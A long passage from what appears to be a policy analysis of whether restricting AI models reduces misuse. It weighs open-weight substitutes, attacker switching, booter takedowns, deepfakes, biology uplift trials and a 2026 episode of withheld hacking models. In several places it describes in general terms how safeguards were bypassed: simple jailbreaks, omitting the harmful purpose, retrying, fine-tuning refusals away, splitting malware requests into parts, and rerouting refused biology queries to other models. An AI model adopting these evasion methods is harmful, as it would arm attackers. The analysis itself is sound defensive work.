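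If a restriction blocks 80% of misuse and 60% of the people it blocks switch to an open-weight model, the formula b(1 − s·r) gives a 37% fall in harm in the first case and 68% in the second. Success rates are a crude stand-in for harm, and the tests were artificial. A single value of r for open-weight models would still be misleading, because restricting an ability that people can already download reduces harm much less than restricting one that only the newest closed models have.

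For many kinds of misuse, r was already close to 1. A scammer who wants fluent messages in a foreign language, or a beginner who wants simple malware, doesn't need the best model available. The lag affects only people whose plans depend on abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

### Safeguards that users can remove

The refusals that developers had trained into these models were weak. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 did not refuse any of the 13 attacks.

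In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests with a plainly malicious purpose, even when the testers added a public jailbreak. But it never refused on ten exploit-writing tasks that did not mention a harmful purpose, so an attacker can leave out why he wants the exploit. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again a few times.

All these tests relied on prompts. A user who has the weights on their own machine can also change the model itself so that it stops refusing. CAISI did not test altered versions, and it treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. Vonk puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at about $1,200. One person can pay this and give the altered model to others. Altered versions already circulate online, according to the French news site Le Fil IA (2026), which summarised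 reporting by the technology site The Decoder.

An open-weight model altered to remove its refusals is like a shared jailbreak that the developer can never fix. Once a copy is in circulation, people can expect to keep finding copies. The original model's refusals may still deter someone who asks once and gives up, but they do little to stop someone willing to search for an altered copy.

### Cost, hardware and skill

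Open-weight models are cheap to run on someone else's servers. AISI used the developers' advertised prices to estimate the cost of one long run on its simulated network.

| Model | Cost of one run on the simulated network |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | about $85 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 |

The cost difference was also large on short tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can use either kind of model therefore has a financial reason to choose the open one, even when access to the closed one is unrestricted.

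However, these prices are for using the model through its developer's own service, where the developer can see the requests and close the account. An attacker who wants privacy has to rent or buy hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on specialised data-centre chips. Irregular gives the model's size as 750 billion parameters. CAISI used a compressed format that stores each parameter in one byte, so the weights alone take up about 750 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer's graphics card can hold.

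Capable models are getting easier to run on ordinary hardware. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, less than half as many as the model it replaced, although it is much better at hacking. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards trailed the best models by a year or less. A writer at Lawfare expects that everyone will have a model as good as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". That may turn out to be true of any one capability, given enough time, but the models an attacker can run at home today are still worse than the best models.

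Skill is a more complicated barrier. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, points out that finding an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use a browser exploit like the one Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3, a criminal still has to set up a website and get victims to visit it, which is a good reason to expect less harm than the exploit scores suggest. But a criminal with an exploit from a closed model would face the same extra steps, so they lower r only if the closed model would have done some of them for him.

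A novice therefore loses more than an expert when he has to switch to an open-weight model. The expert can take over when the model stalls, and may need it only for the parts it does well. Vonk describes an Anthropic researcher who had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour of his own time. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Someone without his training might not have known what to ask for or how to tell whether the result worked.

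Weakness on long tasks matters most when nobody is there to help the model, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If the steps are independent, a model that succeeds at each of 32 steps 99% of the time completes the whole attack 72% of the time, while one that succeeds at each step 95% of the time completes it 19% of the time. The second model could then have an r of about 0.27 for the whole attack, despite being only slightly worse at each step.

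Attackers can make up for some of this unreliability by retrying. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one run out of ten, and at that rate 22 runs would give a 90% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network has no defenders and doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms. A real company might notice repeated failed break-ins, so unreliability is probably a bigger handicap against well-defended targets than against small firms that don't monitor their networks.

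A weaker model can even be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one if he can run it in private. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most cybercrime isn't limited by any single difficult task. A criminal could get more from a fairly capable model that helps with every stage of an attack, from breaking in to spreading through the victim's network, than from a much stronger one that only writes exploits. If a closed model's developer would have banned him early on, the private model could raise r above 1. Nobody has measured how often this happens, and Saxe's argument is strongest for routine crime against weak targets, where the best models add least.

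### Making open-weight models a worse substitute

Since users can remove refusals, some researchers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of small language models. The models knew much less about the subject and did not get worse at other things. They were also much more resistant than models with ordinary safeguards to later attempts to teach them the missing material. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool.

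Filtering suits dangerous knowledge that is fairly separate from everything else, such as how to make a particular pathogen more harmful. Hacking is harder to separate, because a model that understands code well enough to fix flaws can use much of the same knowledge to exploit them. A developer could at least avoid teaching the skill on purpose, but Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

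Filtering one open-weight model's training data reduces the harm done with that model, but it leaves r for the closed models almost unchanged unless every other leading developer filters too. If three open-weight models are equally capable and only two were trained on filtered data, an attacker will use the third.

A developer can instead release a model in stages. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it held back the weights for about two weeks to do more testing and strengthen its safeguards. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. KrASIA reported that Z.ai would at first limit the most sensitive functions to partners and verified users, under a trusted access programme like those of the American companies. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* observes that Z.ai's restrictions were temporary, unlike those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

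Two weeks is roughly a tenth of a four-to-seven-month lag. It gave the partners some time to use the model to look for flaws before criminals had it, but few large organisations can find and fix everything in two weeks. The stronger safeguards were no more successful, as Anthropic's testers were bypassing them most of the time a month after the weights came out.

A longer delay would have given more time but disadvantaged honest users. AISI lists advantages of open-weight models that closed ones can't easily offer, such as keeping data on the user's own machines and knowing that the provider won't change or withdraw the model. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their own systems. Once any delay ends, the developer can't go back to the earlier stage if the model proves more dangerous than the tests suggested.

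### Whether biology shows the same lag

The published lags for dangerous capabilities cover only hacking. AISI's comparison was limited to it, and AISI warns against applying the result to other capabilities. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology, and the model answered more of them, in more detail, than the American models did. But the graders scored only whether it complied and how much detail it gave, so the test measured its safeguards without showing whether its answers were correct.

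GLM-5.2 came much closer to Mythos Preview at answering science questions than at writing exploits. On difficult problems in physics, chemistry and biology, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Mythos Preview 83.0%. On ExploitBench, in the same assessment, they scored 21.4% and 57.2%. In OpenAI's 2025 results, the open-weight gpt-oss was only slightly behind the company's best closed model on practical biology. If knowledge were all that a would-be bioterrorist lacked, an open-weight model might already be nearly as useful as a closed one.

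Test scores can't show whether an open-weight model is an adequate substitute for a restricted one in growing a pathogen, because lack of knowledge may not be what stops an attacker. The work has to be done by hand, with equipment and materials that no model can supply. In contrast, a criminal can test a software exploit on his own computer in seconds, and an AI agent can try hundreds of variations overnight. The difference between two models could matter more in the laboratory than on a written test if the stronger model is better at working out why an experiment failed.

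## Which misusers switch and which give up

A curious teenager and a foreign intelligence service may meet the same refusal, but they have very different means of getting around it. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time horizon. Money, infrastructure and patience help blocked misusers reach a substitute, which raises the switching share, s. Skill and knowledge help them get results from a weaker model, which raises the relative harm, r. Scams, sexual images and work with viruses require different amounts of these attributes, so s and r need separate estimates for each kind of misuse.

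### Cases from the companies' own reports

AI companies publish reports on some of the misusers they catch. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks the company had disrupted since February 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Many of the people in these reports carried on after a refusal or a ban.

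OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the user asked it to polish a status report on the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user's other reports mentioned Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operation's own machines. Most of the campaign posts OpenAI found had no engagement, so there was little harm for the refusal to prevent.

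Some misusers return to the company that banned them. OpenAI disrupted "Stop News", a Russian influence operation, in 2024 and found it using ChatGPT again in 2025. Exposure seems to have changed the operation's methods. Its operators made far fewer images with ChatGPT than before, and the French agency VIGINUM also noticed a steep fall in the operation's use of AI images after OpenAI and Meta exposed it. The operators instead used ChatGPT to write video scripts and apparently produced the videos with other companies' tools.

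Some misusers stay with the same company and use different accounts. Anthropic found one man in Bangladesh rotating through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news. It also banned nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it believes Alibaba was using to copy Claude's reasoning, and the traffic quickly moved to a second pool of accounts. Others switch to another company's model. In 2024, OpenAI banned the people behind an influence operation it called "A2Z", then learned from an Anthropic report that the same actor had been using Claude.

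Organised misusers often have a substitute before anyone blocks them. A Chinese studio that ran fake dating apps used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third model to make profile pictures. A group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, and by the time Anthropic banned the group, it had built simulation software that worked offline without Claude. The ban may still have slowed the group, because its engineers had gone back to Claude within hours of an apparently failed test launch to find out what went wrong.

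### Attackers who never had to switch

Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike examined four hacking groups active between May and August 2026. The groups mostly used Claude, along with some open-weight DeepSeek models. All four got round the models' safeguards, often by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. They already had DeepSeek, so their preference for Claude suggests that they found it more useful and its safeguards not much trouble. In the formula b(1 − s·r), the restriction failed here because b was low, whatever the value of s.

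Misusers can also stay with a restricted model by splitting up the work. When ChatGPT refused to write malware for a Russian-speaking developer, he asked for harmless-looking components, which he probably assembled himself. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer, but its safeguards worked less consistently when he divided the job into small tasks over several sessions. This method favours people who know enough to divide the job and put the pieces together.

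OpenAI concluded in 2025 that its models had given the hackers it caught only what they could have found in public sources. If so, r was close to 1 for them, and blocking them prevented little. OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Anthropic's 2026 report concludes nearly the opposite, that a single person can now run campaigns that used to need a skilled team. One French-speaking activist, working entirely through stolen keys, got into at least 14 of 42 political and media targets. Models improved a lot between the two reports, so both companies may have been right at the time.

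Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Fable or Mythos models. The attackers it caught used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Strict safeguards would produce this pattern if they push attackers towards less capable models, which would mean a high s and an r below 1. But Fable had been on sale for only a small part of the nine months, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse of it.

A Russian-speaking criminal tried over a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and used similar techniques to attack about thirty AI companies in four days. He never reached the unreleased model, but he stole keys for models already on sale and used them in further break-ins.

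### What the companies cannot see

Suppose a developer bans 100 people. Forty give up, 35 move to an open-weight model, and 25 open new accounts, of whom the developer catches 10. So 60% switch, but if the developer counts only the returning users it catches, it will estimate 10%. A reader who generalises from the 10 cases in the developer's report will conclude that everyone comes back.

The choice of cases adds to the bias. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel activity for its September report and warns that this activity is not typical. For a separate analysis, it selected 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 because they had enough detail to assess the attackers' techniques. Someone who asks for malware once, is refused and leaves will rarely provide that much detail, so the sample probably overrepresents persistent people.

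Researchers outside the AI companies can see different parts of the problem, but their methods all start from people who are still attacking, so they miss those who stopped. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' own computers. Such logs could reveal one person moving between Claude, Codex and Gemini, which no single developer can observe. But the analysis concerns cloud-based AI, so it would not capture a move to a downloaded model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) combines evidence from Gemini with investigations of break-ins by Google's Mandiant unit. CrowdStrike could study its four groups because they had left their servers open to anyone, and more careful attackers may behave differently.

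Evidence about open-weight models also doesn't show whether restrictions caused misusers to switch. Hackers on Russian-language forums discussed how easily they could jailbreak GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. An analyst at the security firm Halcyon told Axios that criminals who used to buy malicious chatbots, jailbreaks and stolen keys could now build their own tools with GLM-5.2. A consultant at GuidePoint Security added that most attackers still lacked the skill to use AI on a large scale.

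Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that Chinese state-affiliated groups have used DeepSeek in their attacks, and that these attacks more than doubled after the groups began delegating work to AI. These groups may well have preferred a Chinese model from the start.

Criminals may also appear to have left the commercial models when they have not. Google reported in February 2026 that Xanthorox, a service advertised to criminals as an independent model, relied on jailbroken commercial models.

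The cases suggest that s is high for organised groups with money at stake or a government behind them. The same cases provide almost no information about casual misusers, who may be far more common.

### Police action against booters

The closest measured precedent is the police closure of booters, websites that sell distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks. These attacks flood a target with internet traffic until it goes offline. Prices start at a few dollars a month, and many customers are young people with little technical skill who use booters to knock opponents out of online games or disrupt school exams. Both the websites and the attacks leave traces, so researchers can measure what happens when police close some booters.

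In December 2018, police seized the web addresses of 15 booters. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that one of them had registered a spare address in June and left it unused. Three days after the seizure, the site at the new address was among the million most popular in the world. A 2019 study by Collier and colleagues found that attacks fell for a few weeks, and that the surviving large booters then took over much of the market.

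A larger operation followed. In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 booters, about half of all those operating. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, found that 25 of the 48 came back, half of them within 19 hours, while 23 did not. To estimate the effect on attacks, the team fitted a model of the form

log(expected weekly attacks) = trend + season + β·D

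where D is 1 in the weeks when the seizures might have had an effect and 0 otherwise. The seizures then change the number of attacks by a factor of e^β. The last column of the table is calculated from the values of β that the team published.

| Source of the count | Weekly attacks before | Weekly attacks after | Fall, from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch, a network of decoy machines | about 45,000 | about 25,000 | 39% |
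| AmpPot, another network of decoys | about 80,000 | about 40,000 | 43% |
| Netscout, a security company (attacks of the kind booters usually sell) | about 100,000 | about 70,000 | 16% |
| Booters' own published totals | about 55 million | about 45 million | 13% |

Vu and colleagues put the fall in attacks at 20–40%. Attacks recovered within about six weeks, and in the Hopscotch data they then rose above their earlier level. Attacks often dip around Christmas anyway, so the team treats the measured fall as an upper limit on what the police achieved.

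These figures allow a rough estimate of displacement. Two large booters that survived the seizures accounted for over half of all self-reported attacks, so the seized sites accounted for at most half. If b was 0.5 and attacks fell by 13%, then 1 − s·r was 0.26, so other suppliers or the returning sites replaced about three-quarters of the lost attacks even in the weeks when attacks were down. The true share replaced is lower if the seized sites had less than half the market, and higher if part of the fall was the usual Christmas lull. After six weeks, s·r was close to 1.

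Attacks recovered after the seizures, perhaps because new booters opened or customers found other services. The seized booters that came back under new addresses drew 80–90% fewer visits than before, so a study of the seized sites alone would have overstated the effect. About 75% of the internet addresses that reached the seized sites visited only one of them, so many customers may not have known another booter.

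In a second operation in May 2023, police seized 13 domains belonging to 11 booters, nine of which they had seized before. All 11 returned, typically within two days, and the operation had no clear effect on attacks. Vu and colleagues suggest that takedowns mainly drive out less committed operators. Those who remain have survived one seizure and know how to prepare for the next. If the same applies to AI resellers, a developer may learn little from the first ban about how well later ones will work.

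A much cheaper measure had a longer effect. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that using one was illegal. Collier and colleagues found that attacks on British targets stayed flat for about six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Many customers had thought booters were legal, so a warning could stop them wanting to attack anyone, whereas closing a website left them looking for another.

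Booters are much alike, so their customers are a reasonable guide to casual misusers of AI who want something many suppliers can provide, such as scam messages or simple malware. Their behavior is a poor guide to what someone would do if only one company had the capability they wanted. The comparison is also limited because the police could arrest booter operators and visit customers at home. An AI developer can close accounts and report people to the authorities, but it cannot make users fear a police visit to the same extent.

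### Sexual deepfakes

A person who wants a fake sexual image of someone he knows can use an app, a chatbot or a model on his own computer. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins et al., 2025) studied the models that people had shared publicly for this purpose, many of them on Civitai, a website for image models. On Civitai, 80% of the "Celebrity" models were labeled LoRA, meaning a small add-on file that adjusts a general image model, for example to reproduce one person's face. Making such a file takes little time, computing power or expertise.

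Three suppliers have since closed or tightened their rules. MrDeepfakes, a website for sexual deepfake videos, shut down in 2025. Civitai restricted models of real people's likenesses the same year. In January 2026, Grok, X's built-in chatbot, put limits on images of this kind. Each change affects a different group. When a video site closes, viewers lose a source of videos and makers lose an audience, but the makers still have their software. A ban on likeness models stops new downloads from one website, but people who already have the files can keep using them or upload them elsewhere. Restricting a chatbot affects people who may never have installed an image model and may not want to learn how.

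On this reasoning, s should be lowest among casual chatbot users and highest among people who make models themselves, but the evidence for that order is very thin. Estimating s would require counts of models, visits or images on both the restricted service and its rivals, and those counts would have to measure use rather than the number of files. Suppose a website removes 10,000 likeness models and users upload 2,000 of them elsewhere. Only a fifth of the models have moved, but if those 2,000 had accounted for 90% of the downloads, nearly all the use could move with them.

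The release of a new model can also distort such counts, and the release of GLM-5.2 could have done so during the Fable 5 suspension. Hawkins and colleagues found a sharp increase in deepfake models on Civitai and another host, Hugging Face, in August 2024, when a new image model called Flux came out.

The relative harm, r, is easier to judge. A convincing fake does the same damage to the person in the picture whichever program made it, so r is close to 1 for a misuser with a good substitute. It may be lower if switching also means losing an easy way to spread the image, as when someone who used a chatbot inside a social network has to find his own audience.

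### Biological weapons: the many and the few

In biology, a few capable people may account for most of the danger. If 10,000 curious people each had a one-in-ten-million chance of carrying out an attack, and 10 capable teams each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, the expected number of attacks would be 0.001 from the curious people and 0.01 from the teams. A restriction that stopped every curious person but no capable team would reduce the total by only about 9%. A capable team would probably also do more damage if it succeeded.

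The conclusion reverses if AI makes novices competent enough. If it raised each curious person's chance of carrying out an attack to one in 100,000, the 10,000 curious people would contribute 0.1 expected attacks, ten times as many as the teams. All these numbers are invented, but they show why we need to measure how much AI helps someone without training.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the largest and longest randomised trial in a physical laboratory of whether language models help novices do biology. Novices with access to the models were no more likely than those without to complete a sequence of tasks modelled on reverse genetics, in which scientists build a virus from its genetic material. Few people in either group succeeded, so the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful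 than any single language model, perhaps because watching someone keep a sample sterile or judge whether cells look healthy teaches more than reading a description.

Another trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), gave novices computer-based tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions, and 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming experience did longer coding tasks. This design can test whether AI supplies missing knowledge, but not whether a novice could then do the work by hand. The 47 also had more relevant training than many people would expect of novices.

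The laboratory result is reassuring about models from mid-2025 but much less so about later ones. Anthropic believes its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but it can no longer say the same of its current models. For now, the evidence gives more reason to worry about people who already have laboratory skills.

Anthropic has published five cases involving such people. All were working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them intended harm. The cases are evidence of how capable people respond to a restriction, but not of how terrorists respond.

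Virologists in countries that Anthropic does not serve were using Claude through an unofficial platform. Some were seeking funding for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked the requests, and the company banned the accounts in May 2026. The platform's operator returned within days. He then changed the service to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and tested that requests Claude would refuse never reached Claude. The scientists could switch models without looking for a substitute or knowing they were using one, so for them s was probably close to 1, and r depended on how good the other models were.

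In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on Anthropic's stronger models, so he used two of its weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that they gave him mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design, much less than a stronger model would have given. He switched, but r was low, at least for the help he got from Claude. Anthropic could not see whether he also used another company's model.

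The other three cases show the limits of classifiers. A reseller's customer had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system in about an hour. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins largely without interruption. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, and much of this work could equally lead to medicines. The company concludes that only vetted users should have access to its most advanced biological capabilities. That would exclude more people, but the cases show that some of them would try to get access through a reseller.

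The share of misusers who switch cannot be estimated from five cases. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But that count excludes everyone who was kept away by Anthropic's regional restrictions.

Some safeguards do not depend on which model a person used. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check the sequences customers request and refuse dangerous ones. If this screening stops a given fraction of attempts, it stops the same fraction among people who used Claude, an open-weight model or a textbook. Screening leaves s and r unchanged but reduces the harm by every route. It works less well against a laboratory that already has the virus, and the bird flu researcher's data suggested that his group probably had it.

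### Comparison by type of misuse

The booter figures below come from the calculation above. The other estimates are judgements based on the cases, trials and measurements in this section and on the tests of open-weight models.

| Type of misuse | Likely switching share (s) | Relative harm (r) | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booter attacks (the precedent, without AI) | About three-quarters at first, nearly all after six weeks | Close to 1 | Good on attacks, poor on individual customers |
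| Routine cybercrime and scams | High for organised groups, unknown for casual users | Close to 1 | Weak: many cases, no count of those who gave up |
| Hacking that needs the strongest models | High for skilled groups | Well below 1 until open-weight models catch up | Weak on s, moderate on r |
| Covert propaganda | High for state-backed and commercial operators | Close to 1, though many campaigns reach few people | Weak: cases only |
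| Sexual deepfakes | Probably low for casual chatbot users, high for people who make models | Close to 1 with a good substitute | Very weak |
| Biological weapons, novices | Unknown | Unknown; one trial found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models | Weak |
| Biological weapons, trained scientists | High in the few known cases | Low with a weak model, perhaps close to 1 with a rival's best | Very weak: five cases, no known intent to harm |

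## What a delay is worth: restricted hacking-capable models in 2026

If a developer denies a skilled attacker access to the strongest hacking model, the attacker can wait a few months and download one that is about as good. The formula b(1 − s·r) implies that the restriction would then achieve very little in the long run. Its supporters reply that it only has to keep attackers away from the model until others have repaired the software those attackers would have targeted. Anthropic acted on this argument in April 2026, and by the autumn there was some evidence to test it.

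### The argument for delay

The argument depends on three claims: the capability will spread whatever its developer does, the people who protect computer systems can use the time before then, and their repairs will last.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why capabilities spread. Training a model to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. As the cost of a given capability falls, more people can afford it. The same progress lets the biggest spenders train better models for the same money, so they stay ahead and usually discover dangerous capabilities first. They can use that lead to find flaws in software before others can exploit them with weaker models. How much this helps depends on how long the capability takes to reach malicious users. In some fields, perhaps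 including biotechnology, attackers may have such a large advantage that defenders can't stop them even with a better model.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". She thinks it is futile to try to permanently restrict a fixed level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack a power grid. It would be like controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large plot of land. But she favours holding back open releases for months or years, provided that governments and companies use the time to prepare. They could train the operators of power and water systems, build better defensive tools and plan for recovery after a major attack. Forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier would also lengthen the buffer, because people could start preparing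 sooner.

A well-used delay lowers r, the relative harm in the formula, even after an equally good substitute arrives. If an attacker gets the same ability five months late, and half the damage he could have done has become impossible by then, r is 0.5 instead of 1.

Closing half the flaws in a system usually won't keep out an attacker who can get in through any one of several. Suppose defenders find 80% of the flaws an attacker could use, developers fix 80% of those, and users install 80% of the fixes. That closes 51% of the flaws (0.8³). If any one of five flaws would let the attacker in, and each has that 51% chance of being closed, he has a 96% chance of finding at least one open. If each has a 95% chance of being closed, his chance falls to 23%. As with shops that sell cigarettes to minors, most of the benefit comes when very few openings are left, so a delay too short for finding, fixing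 and installing to be nearly complete may do little to protect a well-chosen target.

### Project Glasswing and the five months after it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could look for flaws in important software. Anthropic said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute supported the claim. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

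Fasano and colleagues report that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that defenders can use a head start, but it is hard to say how much safer it made anyone. Finding a flaw made users safer only after someone had fixed it and they had installed the fix. No one knows how many flaws there were to find, either, so the partners may have found most of them or only a small fraction.

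Anthropic planned to give Mythos to another 70 companies, but the White House opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Lawfare discusses. Meanwhile, OpenAI had made GPT-5.5 widely available, and the UK institute's tests suggested that it might be better than Mythos at hacking tasks. Withholding Mythos from 70 more defenders therefore didn't stop attackers from using GPT-5.5, though they still had to get past its safeguards.

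The export-control order of 12 June then interrupted defenders' use of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. It lasted 18 days, about an eighth of the time defenders turned out to have. But Anthropic's models other than Mythos 5 and Fable 5 remained online.

Attackers also had other models to work with during these months. Lawfare describes how Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, found new flaws with older commercial models and open-weight ones by running them inside software that organised their work. Riegler and colleagues cite a system called AgentFlow, which ran an open-weight model on 192 chips for seven days and found ten unknown flaws in a web browser. The browser's maker confirmed all ten and rated two critical. Better software around an existing model can therefore shorten the delay without a new model being released. Toner lists this among the ways her strategy could fail.

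The case for delay assumes from the start that the capability will spread. Alex Stamos told the newsletter Platformer that open-weight models would match the leading ones at finding bugs in about six months, humanxai (2026) reports. Some commentators concluded that the restriction was already pointless. Wilson and Uren, in *Open weight models make the Mythos debate moot*, took a warning from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as recognition that nobody could any longer limit offensive AI to well-meaning users. That may be right, but it doesn't refute the case for delay.

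In late August, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing exploits. The head start lasted less than five months.

Before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tested it on real software and reported finding 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity and some about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Z.ai had a product to promote, and many of the flaws may have been in projects that Glasswing's partners never examined. But if the count is even roughly right, four months of searching with a stronger model had left many vulnerabilities for others to find.

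### The flaws of October

In the second half of October, software maintainers disclosed so many serious flaws that people began to call the month "Black October". The best known were a pair called PHP2Shell, in PHP, the language behind a large share of the world's websites. They let an attacker run their own code on a server and scored 9.2 on a 10-point severity scale, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026). A flaw in GitLab, which companies use to store and manage code, scored the full 10 and affected versions going back 12 years that customers run on their own servers, according to The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026).

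Defenders found PHP2Shell first, using closed models. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a software developer's account of that week, credits the security companies Calif and Wiz, which worked separately. They used GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, and Calif was taking part in an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. Supporters of restricted access hope the system will work this way. However, the discovery came almost eight weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, so the head start had ended with both flaws still unfixed in software already known to be important.

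Auditors working for the PHP Foundation had reported one of the two flaws in 2024. The foundation set it aside because it had more pressing concerns, its developers couldn't agree on a fix, and nobody could see how to turn the flaw into a real attack. Finding more flaws would not have helped, because too few people had the time and motive to fix them. Silcock points out that language models are good at turning a vague report of a theoretical weakness into a working exploit. Other projects presumably have old reports that they set aside for the same reasons, and they could revisit those reports without access to any restricted model.

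The companies and the PHP developers agreed to keep the flaws secret until a fix was ready, but news of them leaked, and the developers moved the release forward by a day to 21 October. The PHP Foundation blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit working, and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours early. Silcock reports that attackers were exploiting the flaws before the official fix came out. He also reports that some people think the danger was exaggerated, because exploits written by language models can rely on unrealistic assumptions about the target server.

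### When a fix gives away the flaw

A flaw stays repaired only for people who have installed the fix. Everyone else is still running software with the flaw, and the published fix points to it. Security engineers use the term "patch gap" for the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users.

Epoch AI tested how well an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, could use public information to attack the Firefox browser (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*). For each new version of Firefox, the team gave the model only the information that was public when that version came out, including fixes that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had published but not yet shipped. Given up to 48 hours per version, the model produced a working attack on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours, and the computing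 cost about $1,000 per version. The attacks could have stolen files from the computer of a user who merely visited a malicious web page. Neither Z.ai nor any other provider refused the requests, which the team had framed as a security exercise.

An attack cost $1,000 only once everything was in place. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, including building a realistic test environment. They spent a similar amount on Google's Chrome but never broke in. They take little comfort from that failure, because better instructions or a newer open-weight model might have succeeded.

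The six successes are also less independent than they look. The attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw that had a published fix with the same second flaw, which Mozilla didn't know about. The team reported the second flaw and Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, so later attacks should be harder. This also suggests that a single repair can help defenders a lot, because an attack that needs two flaws fails if either one is fixed.

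How often a browser maker releases updates matters a great deal. If fixes become public at random times and ship in the next release, T days after the last one, and an attacker needs a days to build an attack, the average time for which a fix leaves users exposed is

(T − a)² ÷ 2T

provided that T is greater than a, and that users install each release at once.

| Days between releases | Days to build an attack | Fixes that leave users exposed | Average exposure per fix |
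|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2 | 93% | 12.1 days |
| 7 | 2 | 71% | 1.8 days |
| 7 | 0.5 | 93% | 3.0 days |
| 2 | 2 | none | none |

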